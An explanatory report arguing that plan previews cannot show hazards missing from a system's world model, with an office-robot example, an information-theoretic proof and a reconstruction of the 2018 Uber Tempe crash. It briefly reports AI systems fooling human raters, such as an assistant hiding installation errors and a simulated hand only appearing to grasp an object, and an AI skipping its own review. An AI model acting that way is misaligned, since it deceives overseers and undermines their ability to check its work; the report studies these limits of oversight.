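# Why plan previews cannot reveal errors the system's world model fails to represent

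## What a plan preview is and how it is made

A plan preview is a display that shows a person what an automated system is about to do, or what its software predicts will happen, before or while the system acts. For example, a technician wearing a headset can watch a transparent copy of a robot arm make a movement before the real arm does. A screen in a driverless taxi shows passengers the route ahead and the pedestrians near the car. NASA's rover drivers run driving commands through a simulated rover before sending them to Mars. In each case, someone can spot a problem, and usually object, while objecting can still help.

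The system draws a plan preview from its own description of its surroundings, so a danger missing from that description will also be missing from the preview. Several pieces of equipment and software lie between the physical room and the person looking at the screen, and whether that person can see a mistake depends on where in this chain it enters.

### From sensor to reviewer

In an invented but ordinary example, a wheeled delivery robot waits at the door of an office with a parcel for the reception desk, eight metres away. The office is ten metres long and six wide. Two blocks of desks stand in the middle with a gap between them, and a strip of open floor runs along the windows.

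Making a preview starts with the robot's sensors, a camera and a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The lidar sweeps a flat circle about 20 centimetres above the floor and returns a list of distances several times a second. The list doesn't identify objects such as desks or people.

Software turns the numbers into a world model, which is the system's internal description of its surroundings together with its rules for predicting what happens next. For a robot like this one, the description is mostly a map. Nav2's *Environmental Representation*, a manual page for an open-source robot navigation package, describes a "costmap", a two-dimensional grid in which every cell is marked as unknown, free, occupied, or having an "inflated" cost. Programmers usually put the inflated cost in a margin around obstacles so that the robot keeps its distance. With cells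 five centimetres across, the office becomes 24,000 cells. The software marks a cell occupied if a laser pulse bounced back from it and free if the pulse passed through. The camera software adds labels such as "desk" and "person". The prediction rules can be as simple as "if the wheels turn at this speed, the robot will be in that cell a second from now" and "a free cell will stay free".

The planner searches for actions whose predicted results score well by a measure called the objective. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes the planner and the controller, which steers the robot along the chosen path, as separate programs that also hold the map their algorithms read. Suppose the objective adds one point for every cell the robot crosses and four more for each cell inside the margin around furniture. The shorter route, between the desks, crosses 160 cells, 30 of them inside the margin, so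 it totals 280 points. The route along the windows crosses 200 cells, all outside the margin, so it totals 200. The planner returns the window route because its total is lower.

The preview appears on a tablet at reception as a floor plan with the desks drawn in, a dot for each person, and a blue line running along the windows. The reviewer is whoever watches or approves the plan, in this case the receptionist, who looks at the blue line and presses "go" or "stop". In other settings, the reviewer may be a driver, a pilot or a plant operator.

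### Why there is anything to show

Not every automated system could produce that floor plan. The possibility depends on the machine having a model of the world that it can run forward before it acts. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the core of a learned world model as a function that takes the present state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and returns a predicted next state and a predicted reward:

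$$\hat{s}_{t+1},\ \hat{r}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

The planner can feed the predicted state back into the function with another action to get the next state, and repeat this for as many steps as it needs. It adds up the predicted rewards along each sequence, usually giving later ones slightly less weight, and keeps the sequence with the best total. The delivery robot's points are penalties, so its best total is the lowest. When the search ends, the computer has a predicted state for every step of the chosen sequence, and the preview is a drawing of those states.

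Many capable systems have no such function. A model-free policy maps sensor readings more or less directly to an action, after long training by trial and reward. An engineer can display the action, but the system has no predicted future to draw. A system may also have a world model and still produce nothing a person could look at. Zidan and colleagues list the decoder, the component that turns internal states back into images or other observations, as optional. Their example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi by predicting rewards, values and moves in an abstract space of its own, without reconstructing a board. Somebody has to decide to build the part that makes a preview possible, and decide what it will draw.

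Keeping the objective separate from the model also lets a reviewer accept the prediction but reject the score. Suppose the blue line passes a hand's breadth behind a chair where a colleague is sitting. The route scores well because the objective doesn't penalize startling people. The receptionist can still refuse it, because the chair, the colleague and the line are all on the screen. The repair is also easy because, as Zidan and colleagues point out, engineers can in principle pair the same world model with new goals or rewards and keep everything it already represents about how the environment behaves. Previews work best for this kind of error, where the model has the facts right but the objective is flawed.

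### What people hope to gain

Plan previews are meant to catch a bad plan before it does damage. Robot arms are the clearest case, since a collision can break the arm or the object it was reaching for. *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI, 2026) describes control software that lets a general-purpose AI model operate a two-armed robot in simulation. The team first measured how much of the difficulty lay in moving the arm. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, choosing the objects and destinations, 76.2% of 210 test episodes succeeded when a special command moved the objects without an arm. The figure fell to 22.5% when the same model drove the arm through the benchmark's standard interface. The team attributes part of the gap to interfaces that issue each motion without first showing the whole route, so that a collision is discovered only after the arm has moved. Their own software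 compiles every motion into a preview before running it, and it succeeded in 59.2% of the same episodes. The preview can't account for all of that gain, because the software also has better 3D measurement, finer control of the fingers and automatic stops.

The evidence from human reviewers is more modest. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether each of 14 planned arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Participants were right 76% of the time when a headset overlaid the planned movement on the real table, 66% when they saw it on an ordinary monitor, and 60% when they had no preview and kept a thumb on the stop button while the arm moved. The difference between the monitor and no preview was not statistically significant. Everyone did the no-preview condition first, so practice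 may explain some of the later improvement. Still, the headset was clearly more accurate than the monitor, and faster, at about 12 seconds a judgment against 19.

In that experiment, the headset drew only the arm, and participants saw the table and blocks directly. The monitor showed the blocks as a cloud of points from a depth camera. Neither display relied on the planner's list of obstacles, so this arrangement was more favourable than the receptionist's floor plan.

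People who worry about much more powerful AI have had the same hope. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI which carries out commands might have a preview function that describes its actions before it takes them. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, was doubtful in her notes, *Superintelligence 15*. She argued that a description of a large and complicated future has to be a summary, which will include a troubling detail only if the AI has some indication that the detail is troubling. If the AI is wrong about what people value and has no indication of how it is wrong, she found it hard to see how the preview would help. Her point concerns values, but it applies in much the same way to an AI that is wrong about the floor.

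### Live displays and previews approved in advance

The word "preview" covers two arrangements that put quite different demands on the reviewer.

A live display runs while the system acts. Waymo (2019), the driverless-taxi company, describes passenger screens that always show a simplified view of what the car's sensors are detecting, with status messages such as "yielding to pedestrians". The screens explain what the car is doing and reassure passengers, but nobody approves each manoeuvre, and a person who saw something wrong would have seconds to react. The same is true of the display for a human driver supervising an automated car, although that driver can brake.

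When a plan needs approval in advance, the machine does not move until the user has approved it. *ERUPT* (2025) presents a toolkit in which the user drags a virtual robot arm to the place it should reach, asks for a plan, and walks around the virtual arm as it performs the movement. The user runs the plan on the physical arm only after this preview. The user can also add virtual obstacles, for instance where a person is likely to stand, and the planner will route around them. This lets the reviewer add a fact to the world model, but only one the reviewer has thought of.

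Approving a plan in advance gives the reviewer time to think, but the world may change before the plan runs. *Auriga Technical Report* avoids this by pausing the simulation during the review and then replaying exactly the motion in the preview. (The reviewer there is the AI model itself, which may also skip the review to save a step.) A real office can't be paused. On Mars almost nothing changes during a review, and advance approval is the only kind possible because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had produced with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the team first ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked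 more than 500,000 variables.

### Three places where an error can hide

If the plan is bad, the receptionist presses "go", and the robot fails, the error could have gone unnoticed at any of three points in the chain.

The screen may have shown the blue line running straight through a dot marking a person, and the receptionist, who was on the telephone, may not have noticed. The participants in Rosen's experiment were paying attention and had the blocks in front of them, but even with the headset they misjudged about a quarter of the movements. Some of these errors occurred because the overlay did not always line up with the arm, and because the experimenters had stacked the blocks so that no single viewpoint showed them all.

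The display may also leave out something the world model contains. The robot's grid distinguishes unknown cells from free ones, but the designer of the tablet app may have painted both white. Google Design describes Waymo's interfaces as turning the car's data into "tidy visuals" for riders, and Fortune (2017) reported that an early version showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds, to keep attention on pedestrians and cyclists. A blank area on the screen may therefore contain objects in the model. The drawing can also be slightly wrong. *ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested software that converts planned arm movements into files a headset can play. When the plan included joint speeds, the typical error in the replayed joint angles was a few hundred-thousandths of a degree. When the plan had few points and no speeds, it rose to 0.85 degrees. On an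 arm with a reach of 850 millimetres, an error of that size at the base joint would make the hand appear about 13 millimetres from its true position, enough for a scrape to look like a near miss.

The remaining possibility is that the fact was never in the world model. For example, the office might also have a step down, ten centimetres deep, across the strip of floor by the windows. The lidar's pulses travel 20 centimetres above the floor, so they pass over the step and bounce off the far wall, and the software marks every cell along the way as free. The camera software has labels for desks and people but none for steps. The planner still scores the window route at 200 points, and the tablet shows the same blue line.

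Builders of working systems sometimes acknowledge gaps of this kind. Auriga's preview estimates the arm's clearance only from obstacles that the AI model has declared. Its planner does not model contact, so the software detects a collision when the arm strays from the previewed path by more than a set tolerance (10 millimetres by default). The Mars drives are a milder case. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover drivers adjusted the route in a narrow corridor after ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. JPL's account doesn't quite fit this, because it says the AI used the same imagery as human planners, though the only images it goes on to name are orbital.

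A better screen would help with a fact the display leaves out, and a less hurried receptionist would help with a fact the reviewer overlooks. Neither would reveal the step, because the office looks the same on the tablet with or without it. The step is an unrepresented hazard, meaning a danger that is absent from the world model or present only in a form that conceals it. The rest of this report is about such hazards.

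## The argument: two different worlds, one identical preview

Two copies of the office could be identical except for the strip of floor along the windows, which is flat in one and has the ten-centimetre step in the other. The robot stands at the door of each office and takes its readings. The camera images differ, because one shows the edge of the step, but the map does not record the step, so its 24,000 cells are marked the same way in both offices.

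From that point on, the planner chooses the same route in both offices and the tablet shows the same picture, so the receptionist cannot tell from it whether the robot will arrive or fall.

### The argument in symbols

Let $s$ be the state of the world, $\sigma$ the sensors, $m$ the world model, $\pi$ the plan and $v$ the preview. Three pieces of software connect them: $f$ builds the model from the sensor readings, $g$ is the planner together with its objective, and $h$ draws the preview.

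$$m = f(\sigma(s)), \qquad \pi = g(m), \qquad v = h(m, \pi)$$

Suppose two worlds $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same model, so that $f(\sigma(s_1)) = f(\sigma(s_2))$. Then $g$ receives the same input in both worlds and returns the same plan. The drawing software $h$ also receives the same inputs in both worlds and returns the same preview.

This holds however good the software is, because sharper graphics, a 3D view, a spoken commentary and a longer prediction are all different versions of $h$, and each takes only $m$ and $\pi$ as input. The argument assumes that $g$ and $h$ have no other input that depends on the world. If the tablet laid the blue line over a live camera image, $v$ would depend directly on the sensor readings, and the two offices would look different. Participants in Rosen's experiment also had a direct view of the world, because they could see the real table behind the virtual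 arm through the headset.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same structure in training AI systems from human ratings. The rater sees only an observation of each state, and several states can produce the same observation. The rating depends on what the rater believes after seeing the observation, so it cannot separate those states. In the paper's example, a software assistant installs a graphics driver and can hide error messages. The log may show no error message because the assistant left the system untouched, or because the installation failed and the assistant hid the message. The paper's AI system has access to the full state, and training on the ratings can push it towards states that merely look good. The delivery robot differs because the step is missing from its own map as well.

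That difference affects which remedies can work. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a diamond guarded by a camera. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera, so the footage is identical. The contest assumed an AI predictor whose internal state distinguishes the two worlds, and entrants had to find a way to extract that information. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simpler case, in which a simulated robot trained on people's judgments of video clips put its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. A better drawing was enough because the simulation already contained the true positions of the hand and the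 object. Neither a better drawing nor a more honest report would reveal the step.

### When perception is noisy

Real sensors rarely give exactly the same readings twice, so two worlds will rarely produce models that match in every cell. The general form of the argument therefore uses mutual information instead of requiring identical models. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the mutual information between two quantities as the reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other. Here, $I(s;m)$ measures how much a person with the whole world model $m$ could learn about the world $s$.

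The preview depends on the world only through the model. Once $m$ is fixed, any remaining variation in $v$ comes from things like random numbers in the planner's search, which have nothing to do with the office. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain and write it $s \to m \to v$. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(s;v) \le I(s;m)$$

The proof is short. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a Duke University course, writes the information that the last two quantities jointly hold about the first in two ways. In the symbols used here, this is

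$$I(s;m,v) = I(s;m) + I(s;v \mid m) = I(s;v) + I(s;m \mid v)$$

The term $I(s;v \mid m)$ is the information about the world that the preview adds for someone who already has the model. It is zero because $v$ depends on $s$ only through $m$. The term $I(s;m \mid v)$ is the information the model adds for someone who already has the preview, and it cannot be negative. Therefore $I(s;m) \ge I(s;v)$, so the preview cannot carry more information about the world than the model does. The two are equal when the preview keeps everything in the model that bears on the world. Xie summarizes the result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

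The same inequality applies at the previous stage, so the model cannot hold more information about the office than the sensor readings do. The camera readings contained the information about the step, but the labelling software discarded it.

A more skilled reviewer cannot overcome this limit. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) proves an upper bound on how well a robot can do a task with a given sensor, whatever its control method or computing power. The bound depends on how much information the sensor gives about the state, and on how well the robot could do with a fixed action chosen in advance. A reviewer who sees only the preview is in the same situation, with the screen as the sensor and "go" or "stop" as the actions. The second quantity accounts for cases where poor information does no harm. If every floor in the building were flat,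 for example, a robot that could not detect steps would be at no extra risk.

### The risk behind a clear picture

A reviewer who has only the preview must base the decision on it. For any given picture $v$, that person presses "stop" with some probability $r(v)$, which may depend on mood, training or chance, but not on the hidden fact:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid v, \text{hazard}) = P(\text{stop} \mid v, \text{no hazard}) = r(v)$$

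So the reviewer rejects plans with an unrepresented hazard exactly as often as safe plans that look the same.

A road is easier to count than an office. Suppose an automated car's route consists of short stretches, and one stretch in 1,000 contains a hazard. In clear air the model misses 5% of hazards, and in fog it misses 60%. It always draws hazard-free stretches as clear. These rates are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic, not measurements of any system. Over a million stretches the counts are:

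| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches with a hazard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazards the model misses and draws as clear | 50 | 600 |
| Safe stretches, all drawn as clear | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Clear previews in total | 999,050 | 999,600 |
| Risk behind a clear preview | 1 in 19,981 | 1 in 1,666 |

The preview looks exactly the same in fog as in clear air, but the risk in fog is about 12 times higher. In clear air the preview cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, and in fog only to 1 in 1,666. In clear air it also removes about 93% of the uncertainty over whether a stretch is hazardous, measured by mutual information, compared with about 36% in fog. By the data-processing inequality, no other display drawn from the same model could do better.

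Suppose a careful reviewer stops half of all the clear previews at random. In clear air this catches 25 of the 50 missed hazards but also stops 499,500 safe stretches, which is nearly 20,000 needless stops for each hazard caught. A reviewer who stops a larger share at random catches more hazards, but the number of needless stops per hazard stays the same.

Knowing about the fog helps if the knowledge comes from somewhere other than the preview. Suppose an accident is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. In clear air, the expected harm of driving on is 10,000 divided by 19,981, or about half a needless stop, so the reviewer should let the car continue. In fog, it is about six needless stops, so the car should stop. A driver can see the fog through the windscreen, but a remote operator whose screen shows only the model's scene would let the car drive on. Even the driver would have to stop on every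 foggy stretch, because the preview does not show which 600 are dangerous.

If the model also drew imaginary hazards on 1% of the safe stretches, the clear-air risk behind a clear picture would change only from 1 in 19,981 to 1 in 19,781. The calculation also takes the route as given, and this assumption matters more because a planner chooses its route from many candidates. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a summary page on a discussion forum, points out that a search for futures that look good can turn up some that look good only on camera.

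The miss rate is also a crude measure of danger. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, counts missing a nearby vehicle as potentially hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for virtual testing, adds that a car that drops out of the model often but briefly can be less dangerous than one that is missing for a single long interval. For a plan that needs approval in advance, the 5% should therefore be the share of hazards missing at the moment of review. A live display has more chances to show a hazard, as long as the misses are brief.

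### What the errors look like on the tablet

The table shows six ways a world model can be wrong, as each would appear to the receptionist. In each case, the planner worked correctly from the model it had.

| Error | In the office | On the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Object absent | A box of printer paper, 15 cm high, stands on the window strip below the lidar's sweep | Empty floor, with the blue line running through the place where the box stands |
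| Wrong class | A colleague sits on the floor sorting files, and the camera software labels her "desk" | A small desk, which the line passes at the usual distance for furniture |
| Wrong predicted motion | A colleague is walking towards the strip | A dot that stays four metres from the line |
| Wrong own position | The robot is 40 cm closer to the top of a staircase than its map puts it | A line that clears the top stair by 30 cm |
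| Detail too coarse | A cleaner has just mopped the strip | The same white floor as when it is dry |
| No category for the event | A fire-alarm test will release a door, which will swing shut across the strip | An open way through, from start to finish |

Research on automated driving uses similar lists, though the terms vary. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) covers missed obstacles, ghost obstacles, errors in the car's estimated position, and "misdetections", in which the software finds an object but gets its orientation, size or speed wrong, or misreads a traffic light. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups errors by their consequences. If an object is closer than the model represents, or moving at a more dangerous speed, the error is grouped with missed objects, because in both cases the car may fail to brake when it should. Ghost obstacles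 cause needless braking instead. They are also less of a problem for previews, because they appear on the screen and a person can see that the road has nothing there.

The box of paper is missing because the lidar sweeps at a single height. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes a missed object from a "blind region", an area that the sensors fail to observe, often because of where engineers mounted them. The lidar's blind region is everything in the office below 20 centimetres, including the step and the box. Nav2's grid can mark cells as unknown, so the software could mark the unobserved floor that way and the tablet could shade it. But the delivery robot's software marks a cell free whenever a pulse passes over it, even though the lidar hasn't observed the floor there.

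When the model assigns an object the wrong class, the object still appears on the screen, but the model makes the wrong assumptions about it. The map gives the colleague the same clearance as a desk and predicts that she will stay where she is. On a road, the consequences can be far worse. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car killed a woman whom its software had detected but classified at different times as a vehicle and as a bicycle.

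The walking colleague shows how a picture can be accurate now and wrong about the next few seconds. If she and the robot both move at half a metre a second, and each is four metres from the same point on the strip, they will meet there in eight seconds. The tablet shows her correct position at the moment of review, but the prediction rule keeps her there. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes the equivalent for cars, where an error in another vehicle's speed leads to a wrong prediction of its movement and a wrong safety distance. It puts the critical size for position errors at about a metre, half the width of a lane, because an error that large can place a vehicle in the wrong lane.

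The robot can also be wrong about its own position. The lidar measures distances from the robot, so a position error shifts the detected desks on the map by the same amount, and the robot still avoids them. But the lidar can't detect a drop, so somebody has marked the top stair on the stored map by hand, and that mark doesn't shift. The line on the tablet clears the stair by 30 centimetres. If the robot is 40 centimetres closer to the stair than the map shows, its wheels pass 10 centimetres beyond the edge. The preview still looks safe, and adding the missing hazard to the map has not protected the robot.

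Better sensors would not fix the errors with the wet floor or the fire door, because the grid has no place to record whether the floor is slippery and the rule that free cells stay free has no exception for doors. An engineer could add a slipperiness field and a door exception, but only after someone had thought of them.

### What a reviewer can still catch

A preview can still reveal errors that involve facts the model does contain. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) tested a preview built entirely from a robot's own map. Their software turns the map into a simulated room, with a 3D object for each item the robot has detected, and then runs the plan in it. Participants predicted whether plans would succeed from either a view of the map as a cloud of points or a video of the plan running in the simulation. The simulation improved their accuracy by up to 18% on plans that broke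 one of the robot's own rules, such as a plan for a one-armed robot to pick up every block in a tower before putting any down.

The simulation contains that rule and can display an error message when a plan breaks it, so the preview represents this hazard. Anything missing from the map is also missing from the simulation, including harmless details such as the colour of the floor. Gauthier and colleagues also use a language model as a "judge", which reads a list of the plan's changes to the simulation and flags unsafe results. The judge can catch a plan that does harm in the simulated room, but the map limits it in the same way that it limits a human reviewer.

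Previews are also good at exposing a bad objective. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that has the user label situations generated by a learned world model. In a car-racing game, for example, driving onto a new patch of road is good, leaving the road is unsafe, and going back over old road is neutral. The method learned the objective better than methods that used only real experience, and in a simple navigation task the other methods never succeeded. The labels in these experiments came from a simulated user, which is easier to satisfy than a person. The method also depends on the predicted picture showing whether the car has left the road.

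The largest exception is a reviewer who knows something about the world from another source. The receptionist has walked along the windows for years and knows about the step. When she sees the blue line cross that spot, she can tell that the step is missing from the planner's map, because otherwise the route would have gone between the desks. In this case the preview exposes an error in the model because she can compare what it shows with the room.

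Planning researchers have studied cases where a person and a robot have different maps. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores how strange a plan looks by its distance from the plans a person would expect. The best plan on the robot's map can look like a mistake to someone with a different map. The usual example is a search-and-rescue mission where the robot can see fresh rubble and the commander outside has a map from before the disaster. The robot is right, so the remedy is to update the commander's map.

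In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 people to play a robot and explain its routes by marking up a teammate's map. With no length limit, most marked every difference between the two maps. When asked to be brief, most marked only enough to make the route look like the best one.

Explanations like these can list only facts that the robot's map contains. The delivery robot could explain that it took the window route because the gap between the desks is narrow, but it could not mention the step. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes in passing that an explanation may instead turn into an error report if the person discovers that the robot's model is the wrong one. But an odd route shows only that the robot's map differs from the reviewer's, so a reviewer who has learned that the robot usually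 knows better may accept the route.

People can also correct the model when they have a second view of the scene. In *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023), 56 participants worked with a robot arm and a toy hammer, screwdriver and banana. The experimenters made the robot miss one of the three toys in every trial, so the virtual scene contained only two. Participants found the missing toy and added it from a menu, and the planner then took it into account when avoiding collisions. But they could also see a live camera image of the table, and their task was to look for the missing toy. With only the virtual scene, they would have seen two toys and had no reason to suspect a third.

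The display sometimes shows the model's own uncertainty. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a pedestrian who flickers in and out of detection while crossing the road, and *PEM* lists labels that change from one moment to the next. A live display may show the flicker, but a single approved picture may not, and a designer who smooths the display to make it look steadier removes the sign. Similarly, if the tablet shows no pillar where the receptionist knows there is one, she has reason to distrust the rest of the floor plan. These signs help when a hidden hazard disturbs the model without appearing in it. They don't contradict the argument, because a flickering model differs from a steady one, so their previews can differ too.

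Such signs help less the more often they appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flickering label accompanies 30% of the missed hazards on the road and 1% of the safe stretches. In clear air, the label flickers for 15 of the 50 missed hazards and for 9,990 safe stretches, so the risk when it flickers is 1 in 667. That is 30 times the risk for an ordinary clear picture, but a reviewer who stopped every time would stop 666 safe plans for each hazard caught and still miss the other 35 hazards. In fog, the same sign would mean a risk of about 1 in 57. The step in the office would produce no sign at all, because the lidar's pulses cross it cleanly on every sweep.

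## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

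The car's software logged each object it detected, the label it gave the object and the path it predicted for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used this log to establish what the car's world model contained before the impact. The NTSB published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). With the log, we can test a plan preview against a real fatal crash instead of an invented office example.

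### Two rules for predicting movement

The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. The software combined their readings, labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown), and predicted its path from a goal and a tracking history. The goal usually depended on the label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along it. The tracking history was the series of locations where the software had already detected the object.

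Two rules limited these predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as new, with only one known position, from which it could not calculate speed or direction. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", because something unidentified could be heading anywhere. It assumed the object was stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

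Together, these rules meant that the software could not work out that someone was crossing the road if her label kept changing. Each rule sounds reasonable by itself, since most unidentified things near a road are probably harmless and a history gathered under a wrong label may be of little use. The lane widths in the NTSB's account imply that Herzberg walked about nine metres across the road in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, a brisk pace of roughly 1.6 metres a second. A few successive positions would have been enough to predict that she would enter the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them.

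### The log, and the preview it would have produced

The last column of this table is a reconstruction that nobody in the car saw. It assumes a display that shows each object with its current label and predicted path, along with the car's planned route.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Reconstructed preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | A car in the left-turn lanes; the test car's lane is clear |
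| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | An unidentified block, standing still; lane clear |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | A stationary car; lane clear |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | A car driving up the next lane; lane clear |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | A shape that flickers between a still block and a moving car; lane clear |
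| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | A stationary bicycle; lane clear |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | A cyclist riding up the next lane; lane clear |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the test car's lane | A still block at the edge of the lane, with the planned route bending round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the test car's own lane | A cyclist directly ahead, riding in the same direction, and no usable route round |
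| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the test car's own lane | The same cyclist, now much closer, and a plan to slow down gradually |

The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when its radar first detected her. For more than four seconds after that, as the car covered most of the distance, a plan preview would have shown a clear lane.

The preview would have been most misleading 1.5 seconds before impact, when it would have shown both the hazard and a plan that appeared to avoid it. The software took Herzberg for a stationary object and planned to pass to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, so the planned route bent in the direction she was going. About 0.3 seconds later, the software detected that the plan no longer worked.

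Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian was a bicycle traveling along the car's lane, when she was crossing it. It recognized an emergency because she was already in front of the car, but it still had not detected the crossing motion that put her there.

The car's speed would also have been a poor clue. It fell from 44.8 mph to 43.2 mph between 3.9 and 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact, but someone watching might have taken this for a response to the object on the left.

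### Detected, but as the wrong thing

The log contains no "pedestrian" label for Herzberg. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. News coverage often described the failure more simply. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car did not stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers, and wrongly listed "pedestrian" among the labels the software gave Herzberg.

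The NTSB's wording partly suggests this second reading. In one passage, the agency says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But the agency's analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians, and its description of the prediction rules covers pedestrians away from crosswalks. Although the software didn't assign these pedestrians a goal of crossing, it might still predict a crossing from their observed movement as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled Herzberg as one.

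The system detected her and tracked her until the impact, but it misclassified her and predicted her path incorrectly. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. These mistakes combine two of the delivery robot's errors, the colleague labelled as a desk and the colleague whose dot stays still.

People at Uber knew about the danger that the model left out. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers by using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while testing. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the software did not include jaywalking as a possible goal for a pedestrian, so a preview drawn from it could not have shown that danger.

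### What a watchful person might have noticed

A live display could still have given an attentive viewer some hints, because the viewer would remember Herzberg's earlier positions after the software discarded them. Over four seconds the shape would have moved sideways from the left-turn lanes to the edge of the test car's lane, while each prediction showed it either standing still or driving forwards. Cars do not move sideways, so the viewer might have realized that the label was wrong. This is consistent with the argument about identical previews, because each position was in the model at the time, even though the software did not use the earlier ones in its predictions. A single picture submitted for approval would have shown only one position.

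The label's changes, which were most rapid for about a second, were another hint, but the NTSB's account does not report how often the labels of harmless objects changed in the same way.

The operator could have seen more through the windscreen than from either hint. Four days after the crash, at about the same time of night, a police officer drove the same SUV slowly towards a colleague who stood with a bicycle near where Herzberg had started to cross. The driver could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). Drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their lane, and the road bends there. Allowing for this, the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The reconstructed preview would have shown an object in the car's lane only 1.5 seconds before impact.

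A camera feed might have shown less than the view through the windscreen. In recordings from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. Investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than the dash-camera video suggests.

### The last 1.2 seconds

Once the software had recognized the emergency, a different design decision kept it from braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the one-second delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another route, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

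The car alerted the operator only when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's account puts the alert at the start of the suppression. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. It would brake at the permitted maximum only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Even without the suppression, the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have been a serious handicap, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum and only 1.2 seconds were left when the suppression began.

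The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB could not tell whether the planned slowdown had started before the operator took over.

Some published figures differ slightly because they come from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds. It also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, whereas the final report describes the alert at the end of the suppression.

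### What the operator had in front of her

Uber had mounted a tablet over the Volvo's central screen. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it while the car was moving. Operators could also tap it once or twice to note an unusual event. The tablet did not show the objects the software had detected or their predicted paths.

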